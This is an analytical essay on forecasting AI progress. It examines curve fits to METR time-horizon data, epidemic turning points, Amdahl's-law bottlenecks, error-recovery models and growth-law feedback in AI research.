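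They also ran a simulation in which they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points, all taken before the inflection point. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate over 500 repetitions was 0.88. But they had assumed at the start that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so guessing the middle of that range without the data would have given exactly the right answer. They caution that the uncertainty in any single trial is much larger than the average suggests.

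S-curve fits also tend to err by placing the inflection point close to the present, as Sandberg and colleagues found. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s, while production kept rising. A logistic fit to AI data that puts the inflection point near the latest observation is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, because such fits would often do so even without one.

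An analyst can test a curve's predictions by hiding the latest points, fitting the curve to the rest and checking how well it predicts the hidden ones. This is a better test than how closely the curve matches the points it was fitted to, but it covers only the period of the hidden points. In the example of shrinking doublings, the wrong exponential would pass a three-month test and then be wrong by nearly a factor of 4 nine months later.

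A famous hyperbolic forecast stayed accurate for much longer than that. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the population researcher Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The real margin of error was five and a half years either way.

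Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. Yet its growth rate had been falling since it peaked in 1964. The curve has a q of about 1, so it required a growth rate of about 3% a year in 1994 and 6% in 2010. Hüsler and Sornette put the actual rate in 2010 at 1%. For three decades, then, the size of the population did not show that the acceleration had ended, although the growth rate did. The date of the singularity was never well determined either. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

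### What epidemics show about turning points

Epidemiologists have studied the problem closely because governments need to know when an outbreak will peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, healthy people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p (this q has nothing to do with the one in the hyperbolic formula). Confinement makes infections decline only if:

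R₀ × p / (p + q) < 1

R₀ is the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of the epidemic. If the left side is above 1, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so a slowdown doesn't show that the epidemic is about to peak.

Using data up to 29 March 2020, the model gave a 26% probability that the measures then in force would produce a peak. Infections peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

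Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with complete, error-free simulated data. The possible futures still spread widely, because tiny differences in the parameters grow exponentially. More data did not always reduce the uncertainty.

Turning points are easier to recognise afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of SARS in Toronto, found that its method could have detected three turning points 5 to 10 days after they happened, or after 5 to 10 new daily counts. The dataset that Ge and colleagues used contains only ten leading AI systems from 2024 and 2025 combined, so at that rate 5 to 10 new data points would take one to two years to collect.

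AI forecasters are worse off than epidemiologists in other ways. Population size limits how many people an epidemic can infect, whereas nobody knows where the ceiling for AI capability is, or whether there is one that matters. Epidemiologists have also watched many outbreaks from beginning to end.

But the Spanish result may exaggerate the difficulty of short-term AI forecasts. Uncertainty was greatest in regions close to the threshold between decline and renewed growth, while in several others the model gave almost no chance that the first lockdown would stop the spread. AI progress may not be near any such threshold. The epidemic model also has no equivalent of AI research speeding itself up. The result is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know when a growth curve will bend, but it gives no reason to expect an acceleration.

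## What curve fits to AI capability data have found

Most arguments about whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down rely on one series of measurements by METR. The series began with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, and METR has kept adding new AI systems to it. Analysts have fitted exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves to the series and drawn opposite conclusions. They disagree partly because of how METR converts test results into hours.

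### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI systems self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. In the original set, the shortest task took a person about a second and the longest took 16 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that there were typically about four attempts per task, but that METR had too few valid times for 29% of the tasks and had to use an expert's estimate instead. The professionals are new to each project, so a two-hour task might take someone who already knew the code much less time.

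Each AI system attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The constants a and b differ between systems. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). This single number summarises very mixed results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third and always failed another third, and its results on the rest varied from one attempt to the next.

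The error bars on time horizons grow as AI improves, because fewer tasks are hard enough for the system to fail. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, so its 98% success rate on 82 tasks of under four minutes added almost no information. The estimate depends mostly on a few long tasks. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, a system that solves 12 out of 20 eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 12 hours, and one that solves 14 has a horizon of about 19 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

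The human times are uncertain too, and METR's original analysis treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the results. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the growth rate stays the same.

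METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, though this possible bias remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. The measured horizons of recent AI systems would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and true growth would be faster than the chart suggests.

### The shrinking doubling time

In the original series, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the doubling time may have been four months in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated separate rates for 2024 and 2025. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* found that these changes made the estimated pace much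 faster. On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months |
| METR, July 2025 | 2024 | possibly 4 months |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | about 6 months |
| Greenblatt | 2025, until August | about 4.4 months |
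| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | pace in early 2026 | about 3.6 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues | pace in November 2026 | about 3.6 months |

The two estimates for 2024 differ by half, although they were made only about a month apart. Estimates for single years are unreliable because a year contains only a handful of record-setting systems. The overall change from seven months to under four is much larger than these analysts' disagreements, so it is probably real. It is harder to say when the change happened and whether it is continuing.

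Changes in the tasks make this harder still. The November revision added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public AI systems reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. Joining these two points would give a doubling time of nearly eight months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown from 12 hours to about 68 hours by November.

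This doesn't show that progress slowed. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, since so few of the old tasks were that long, or the new tasks may be harder than old tasks of the same length. A doubling time is meaningful only if the earlier and later systems attempted comparable tasks.

AI systems did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI systems had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved AI coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers and is harder to apply when answers can't be checked quickly. But Kinniment and colleagues found that AI systems also improved on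 the hard-to-score tasks.

Real work inside AI companies may differ from the test tasks even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would only delay AI's effects, by about a year and a half for a factor of 33 at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the gap will keep growing, and the test results will become a worse guide to AI's effects on research. But four months is a very short period for estimating a growth rate.

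### A logistic curve with a low ceiling

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 systems that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that progress had already passed its fastest stage. METR had also considered logistic curves in its original paper, but put the inflection point far in the future.

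Much of this difference comes from the choice of scale. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the raw horizons, so the early systems, which show most of the exponential growth, hardly affected the logistic fit. The logistic fit's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not fitted its curve to minimise that error. Neither fit was tested on later data.

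The paper shows the fitted ceiling only in a graph, but the inflection date allows a rough estimate, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling on that date. The date falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's horizons for them as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. Doubling these gives a ceiling of roughly three to three and a half hours. Even if the curve had reached GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes by June, the ceiling would be only 4 hours 34 minutes.

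AI had passed that level before the paper came out. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives its horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. Given the error bars, that result alone would not have settled whether AI had passed the level. But Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is about six times the highest estimate of the ceiling. If that figure were too high by a factor of 2.3, the corrected horizon would still be more than twice that estimate.

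The measurements refute this curve, but not every logistic curve. If the ceiling were 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, a logistic curve at 27 hours would have reached only 16% of its ceiling, and its growth rate would be only 16% below its starting value. Small differences in early data can produce very different estimated ceilings, which METR had given as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve.

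The shrinking doubling time is a problem for a single logistic curve covering all the years since 2019, because the growth rate of such a curve can only fall, and the measured rate roughly doubled. A logistic curve that begins with the systems of 2024 avoids this problem, and a combination of several curves, which Ge and colleagues also proposed, avoids it too.

### S-curves multiplied together

Their second model treats AI capability as a product of separate technologies. One is the base language model, which developers improve with more data and computing power. The other is reasoning, which developers add by training a system to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Each technology follows its own S-curve, and the second multiplies what the first can do:

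capability = base × (1 + c × reasoning)

Here c measures how much reasoning can add. When reasoning is poor, the bracket is close to 1 and capability grows only as fast as the base. As reasoning improves, the bracket grows too, so total growth speeds up for a while even though each technology has a ceiling. The fit to METR's data puts the base curve's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's at 6 June 2026.

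Ge and colleagues also proved a result about a simplified version with any number of technologies. They multiplied k identical S-curves, S, whose inflection points are evenly spaced at a distance d of at least 2:

f(t) = S(t − d) × S(t − 2d) × … × S(t − kd), where S(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)

Until t = 0, the product of the S-curves stays within a factor of 5 of an exponential with growth rate k. After the last inflection point, it stays at at least a quarter of its ceiling. This is because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. Each S-curve grows at a rate of nearly 1 until it approaches its inflection point, and nearly 0 once it is well past it. The product's growth rate is therefore roughly the number of S-curves that have not yet flattened.

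If 20 of the curves are still rising and one flattens, growth falls by only 5%, and nobody could distinguish the product from an exponential. If only two are still rising and one flattens, growth halves. A plateau can therefore follow a long, steady exponential, and whether it does depends on how many more breakthroughs there are. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology, since it can't be answered by fitting curves.

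The theorem can explain steady growth followed by a slowdown, but it cannot explain why the doubling time in METR's data fell by half. In the simplified product, S-curves flatten one after another and no new ones appear, so the growth rate never rises. The fitted model can explain the faster growth because the 1 in its bracket keeps reasoning from having much effect until it has become good enough.

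Even so, its forecast was too low. It stayed close to METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Doubling GPT-5's time horizon every seven months gives only about 7 hours by that July, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. These results count equally against METR's exponential. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

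### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted later data, using four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, in which an AI system has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools

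The researchers fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant doubling time when fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon. The most extreme was a hyperbola. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and for the rest.

They fitted each curve to the first few data points and checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, the pair of lines gave the best predictions and beat the single straight line, which is strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others, and their line was two to three times as steep.

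Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the best one on each measure. To find these near-ties, Epoch AI repeated the comparison while leaving out single observations or blocks of 10% of the data. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting it best. Reasoning models brought no visible acceleration there, perhaps because developers had not focused on tasks with so few attempts and no tools. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone unnoticed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* similarly found that one curve fitted its results from June 2023 to February 2026 very well, although a language model had estimated how long the tasks would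 take humans.

The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They also include many of the same AI systems, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence for a general acceleration.

The test on later data also has a weakness. The researchers fitted each curve without the later results, but they already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had been important. A forecaster in early 2024 could have fitted a straight line or a hyperbola, but would have had no reason to divide the systems into these two groups. The success of the pair of lines is therefore better evidence about what happened than about how well anyone could have predicted it.

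### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

The pair of lines and the smoothly accelerating curves fit the data almost equally well, but they imply very different futures. The pair of lines implies a one-time change, such as the introduction of reasoning models, after which progress continues at a new constant rate until something else changes. Continued acceleration would require a cause that keeps getting stronger, as it would if better AI did more and more of the research.

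The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and shows what three patterns would imply.

| Doubling time from now on | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| Stays at 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Starts at 3.6 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

After a year, the two faster patterns differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is well within the possible error in the human times. After two years, one gives a little over a year of full-time work and the other more than 18 years.

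There is also an argument for the slowest pattern. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing budgets only while it is a small part of those budgets. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure for November does not show a slowdown, but the predicted period does not end for another year.

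The estimates from early 2026 and from November both put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If each doubling since the first estimate had taken 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen below three months. The matching estimates favour a constant rate only slightly, because the tasks changed in between and an estimate based on a year or more of past systems reacts slowly to a recent change.

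A different measure suggests that the pace has continued to change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of progress at the AI company Anthropic. METR found that capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

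If that is right, reasoning models were not the only cause of faster progress. But the earlier period includes several months before the first reasoning model, so some of the doubling may come from the change that Epoch AI had already found. Outsiders can't easily check how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

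### Task length and difficulty

All these comparisons of time horizons assume that a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used how often each system solved a task to estimate the task's difficulty for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task took people.

Task difficulty generally rose in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans need, as METR's formula assumes, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

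As a result, the same progress can look smooth or abrupt depending on the scale. In this invented example, an AI developer improves a system's ability by one unit every six months. Each unit doubles the odds of success on any given task. Each unit also doubles the time horizon, except that one unit takes it from 2 minutes to 30.

| Month | Ability | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
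| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 11% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 minutes | 20% |
| 12 | 2 | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 18 | 3 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 24 | 4 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 30 | 5 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 36 | 6 | 8 hours | 89% |

Ability rises in a straight line. The time horizon grows 15-fold between months 6 and 12, doubling about every month and a half, and then returns to doubling every six months. The success rate seems to speed up until the middle of the period and then slow down. Someone looking only at the time horizon might wrongly suspect a breakthrough in the first year, and someone looking only at the success rate might wrongly expect a plateau after the third year.

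None of these scales is right for every purpose. An employer deciding which jobs to give an AI system may care most about the time horizon or the success rate. Ability is probably more useful for judging whether AI research is speeding up, but it has no natural unit, it is estimated with a statistical model, and equal steps in ability need not take equal amounts of research.

METR's published chart does not show a leap like the one in the example. METR's formula assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length, which spreads the effect of the flat region over the whole scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons, after a simple rescaling, almost exactly matched their own estimates of ability. The match with their corrected time horizons was less close. The chart may therefore be a better measure of AI's ability than of the length of tasks it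 can do.

The flat region can't explain the fast growth since 2025. Difficulty rises almost in a straight line again beyond 30 minutes, and the best systems already had horizons above an hour by April 2025, up from about 4 minutes for GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the different methods gave nearly the same success curves.

Future measurements may be harder to interpret. The tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined took people no more than about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take weeks. An AI system that can manage a week-long project may already be able to do much of the work in a month-long one. Time horizons would then rise sharply without any change in the pace of AI research, and the chart would look much as the fast view predicts. If longer projects instead require some skill that shorter ones don't, horizons could stall while ability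 kept improving at the same rate.

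## How smooth progress can lead to an abrupt change

Even a perfect record of past progress might give no sign of an abrupt change ahead. In a threshold model, inputs change smoothly, but behaviour changes abruptly when some quantity passes a critical value. For example, water that cools by one degree an hour stays liquid until it reaches freezing point, then starts to freeze. AI research may also have critical values, in the share of the work that AI does, how reliably AI recovers from mistakes, and how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvements.

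### Bottlenecks in research

Suppose AI takes over some of the tasks in AI research and people still do the rest. Let f be the automated share, counted by how much of the original working time those tasks took. If AI does them s times as fast as people did, a project that used to take a year now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If tasks that take up a fraction f of the work time are done s times faster, the whole job gets 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents. If the automated tasks take almost no time, f/s is close to zero and the speedup is about 1/(1 − f).

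| Automated share f | Speedup if automated tasks take no time | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1 | no limit | 10 |

Suppose f rises in a straight line, by ten percentage points a year, and automated tasks take no time. Each year removes a tenth of the original human work. After the first year research is only 1.1 times as fast, because 90% of the work is still there. After five years it is twice as fast. In the ninth year the remaining work falls from 20% to 10%, and the speedup jumps from 5 to 10. In the tenth year the last of the human work is automated and no longer limits the speedup.

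*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a real figure that resembles f. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. With f at 0.26, the formula gives a speedup of 1.35. Two more rises of 25 points would bring the speedup to 4.2, and over the last 24 points it would grow without limit as f approached 1. This is only a rough guide, since AI also speeds up work that people still lead, and the company's figure may not measure shares of working time.

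The break at the end depends on f reaching 1 in equal steps. But the last tasks remain because they are hard to automate, so progress on them may well be slower. If the human share instead halves every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the speedup doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth with no break. The break also depends on automated tasks taking almost no time. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, going from 90% automation to 100% less than doubles the pace of research.

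Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates higher ceilings because in his model a laboratory moves the money it saves on automated tasks to the remaining human ones. In his example, machines initially account for a third of research spending. If AI then takes over 90% of the human tasks and does them infinitely well, progress becomes 225 times as fast. If it takes over only 25%, progress becomes 4 times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however capable it is. The speed of progress still rises most steeply as AI takes over the last human tasks. The higher ceilings apply only where extra people or money can shorten the remaining tasks, which isn't possible when researchers are waiting for an experiment to finish.

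AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and adding more AI researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a model in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, with computing power held fixed, would make software progress about 30 times faster. A bottleneck of this kind limits the speedup but still allows a very large one.

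*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used the bottleneck argument against the AI 2027 scenario. One answer, in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, is that the scenario's milestones already refer to the weakest capability. The "superhuman coder" milestone requires an AI to beat all research engineers at every pure engineering task, including any that would otherwise hold up the work. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it means the hardest engineering tasks determine when the milestone arrives, so the objection becomes a reason to expect a later date.

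### Recovery from errors

AI systems that work for hours make mistakes, but only the mistakes they fail to repair ruin the result. Suppose unrecovered errors occur at a constant rate of e per hour, where the hours are those a skilled person would need. The chance of getting through a task of t hours without one is exp(−et). Setting this chance to 50% gives the time horizon:

time horizon = ln 2 / e ≈ 0.693 / e

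The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In the model, a time horizon is like the half-life of a radioactive isotope, whose atoms are equally likely to decay at any moment.

In the next table, an AI system always makes 0.8 mistakes an hour, and only its ability to notice and repair them improves.

| Mistakes repaired | Unrecovered errors per hour (e) | Success on one-hour tasks | Time horizon |
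|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08 | 92% | 8.7 hours |
| 92.5% | 0.06 | 94% | 11.6 hours |
| 95% | 0.04 | 96% | 17.3 hours |
| 97.5% | 0.02 | 98% | 34.7 hours |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | no limit |

The first three of the four equal steps extend the limit by 2.9, 5.8 and 17.3 hours, and the fourth removes it. Each step raises the success rate on one-hour tasks by only about two percentage points.

Ord pointed out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an unlimited time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

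The assumption of a constant error rate has not held up well. It implies that the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord gave up the assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve:

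chance of success = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale. The error rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that such curves can't show what happens within a task. Suppose an AI makes 0.2 unrecovered errors an hour on half of all tasks and 0.02 on the other half, with both rates constant. In the combined success curve, the error rate would seem to fall from about 0.11 an hour at the start to about 0.03 between the tenth and twentieth hours, because the long tasks that the AI completes are mostly the easy ones.

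Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested an assumption of this kind in four experiments with two AI models. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps, largely because the longer tasks came with longer lists to read.

An error rate that falls as a task goes on would make the time horizon rise more steeply. With k at 0.6, halving the error rate throughout a task multiplies the horizon by 3.2 instead of 2. Zhao's experiments are a more serious problem for the threshold. If steps become harder inside longer tasks, AI could nearly eliminate unrecovered errors in ten-hour tasks and still make many in hundred-hour ones. The time horizon would then keep rising, but not abruptly. The same is true if e halves every year instead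 of falling to zero in equal steps, because the horizon then doubles every year.

The best candidate for a real example is software that AI can easily test. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how AI systems write tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so that a bad decision rarely ruins the project. The post estimated in early 2026 that the 50% horizon on such tasks, when they need few new ideas, was between a month and several years. It estimated that the horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's. It also argued that this horizon was already growing superexponentially, because an AI system that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can in principle handle tasks of any length.

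The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from one researcher's trials and some demonstrations. The post also reports that AI still has poor judgment where it can't easily check its work, and that judgment improves more slowly than other skills. The time horizon could therefore become practically unlimited for work that AI can easily check while remaining short for work that it can't.

### Feedback and the growth law

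Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. Many models describe this feedback with one equation, in which A is a measure of AI capability and k is a constant (no relation to the k for error rates):

rate of improvement = k × A^r

The proportional growth rate is then k × A^(r−1). If r is below 1, growth slows as A rises. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In this table, the first doubling always takes a year.

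| r | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 months | 20 years | Ever slower growth |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | Infinite after 7.7 years |

Progress does not visibly change when r passes 1. When r is 0.99, each doubling takes 0.7% longer than the last, and when r is 1.01, each takes 0.7% less time. These paths lead to opposite long-run outcomes, but for many years no one could distinguish them using any existing measure of AI capability.

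Ord derives r from a standard model in growth economics, in which L is the amount of research labour:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ describes returns to research labour. Doubling the labour multiplies progress by 2^λ, so λ is 1 if progress doubles too, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β if research labour stays the same.

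As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, L depends on A. Let A be the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and C the amount of computing power. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth law with r = 1 + λ − β. So r exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra research labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

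Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the evidence points this way. Chan and colleagues define r differently, as λ/β, so it also crosses 1 when λ equals β. They cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the 90% intervals for two of the three include values below 1.

The average estimates behind these figures are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is 1.39 by Ord's definition. A λ above 1 is suspicious because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, even though researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may attribute some of its effects to researchers. If so, r would be lower with computing power held fixed.

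### Why the data barely show r before automation

Two possible worlds could both have a β of 0.8. In one, λ is 1, so full automation would give an r of 1.2 and progress would accelerate. In the other, λ is 0.6, so full automation would give an r of 0.8 and progress would slow down.

Suppose AI supplies 10% of research labour in both worlds and then doubles in efficiency. Total labour rises by 10%, which speeds up research by 10% in the first world and 6% in the second. Changes in hiring, funding and computing power would easily hide this difference of four percentage points. After full automation, the same doubling of efficiency doubles all research labour. Allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, the growth rate then rises by 15% in the first world and falls by 13% in the second.

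Researchers can instead try to estimate the exponents from history, by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train AI to a given level, include factors of 3, 3.5 and 10. Staff at leading companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and the total stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. Depending on which figures we combine, the ratio of the growth rates, which estimates λ/β, is between 0.9 and 3.3, a range that includes the critical value.

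They also try to estimate the present feedback directly. For progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, and think it has been rising. That would be below the threshold, but they call the calculation rough, and it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

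The speed of progress in a given year doesn't show whether feedback in AI research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), more money and computing power can produce rapid progress even when the feedback is below that threshold. Feedback can also pass the threshold while progress still looks ordinary, because the acceleration starts from zero and builds up gradually.

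### The time each round takes

In the growth law, improvement is continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They use one system to help design the next, which they then train, test and put to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and finds that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

Suppose r is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A. A is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. This growth is superexponential, but A is finite at every date because any period contains a finite number of rounds, each of which adds a finite amount.

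Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and improvements to add up without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years. Even adding 1 to A every round is then enough for a singularity. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, no amount of improvement per round can produce one.

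Continuous models also allow superexponential growth without a singularity. If capability A improves at a rate of A × log A, it grows double-exponentially. This is a narrow special case in continuous models, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal kind of explosion once a model includes generation times.

Real generation times probably have a minimum. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for the model's main training, to decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones continue. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but nobody knows how much improvement this would allow.

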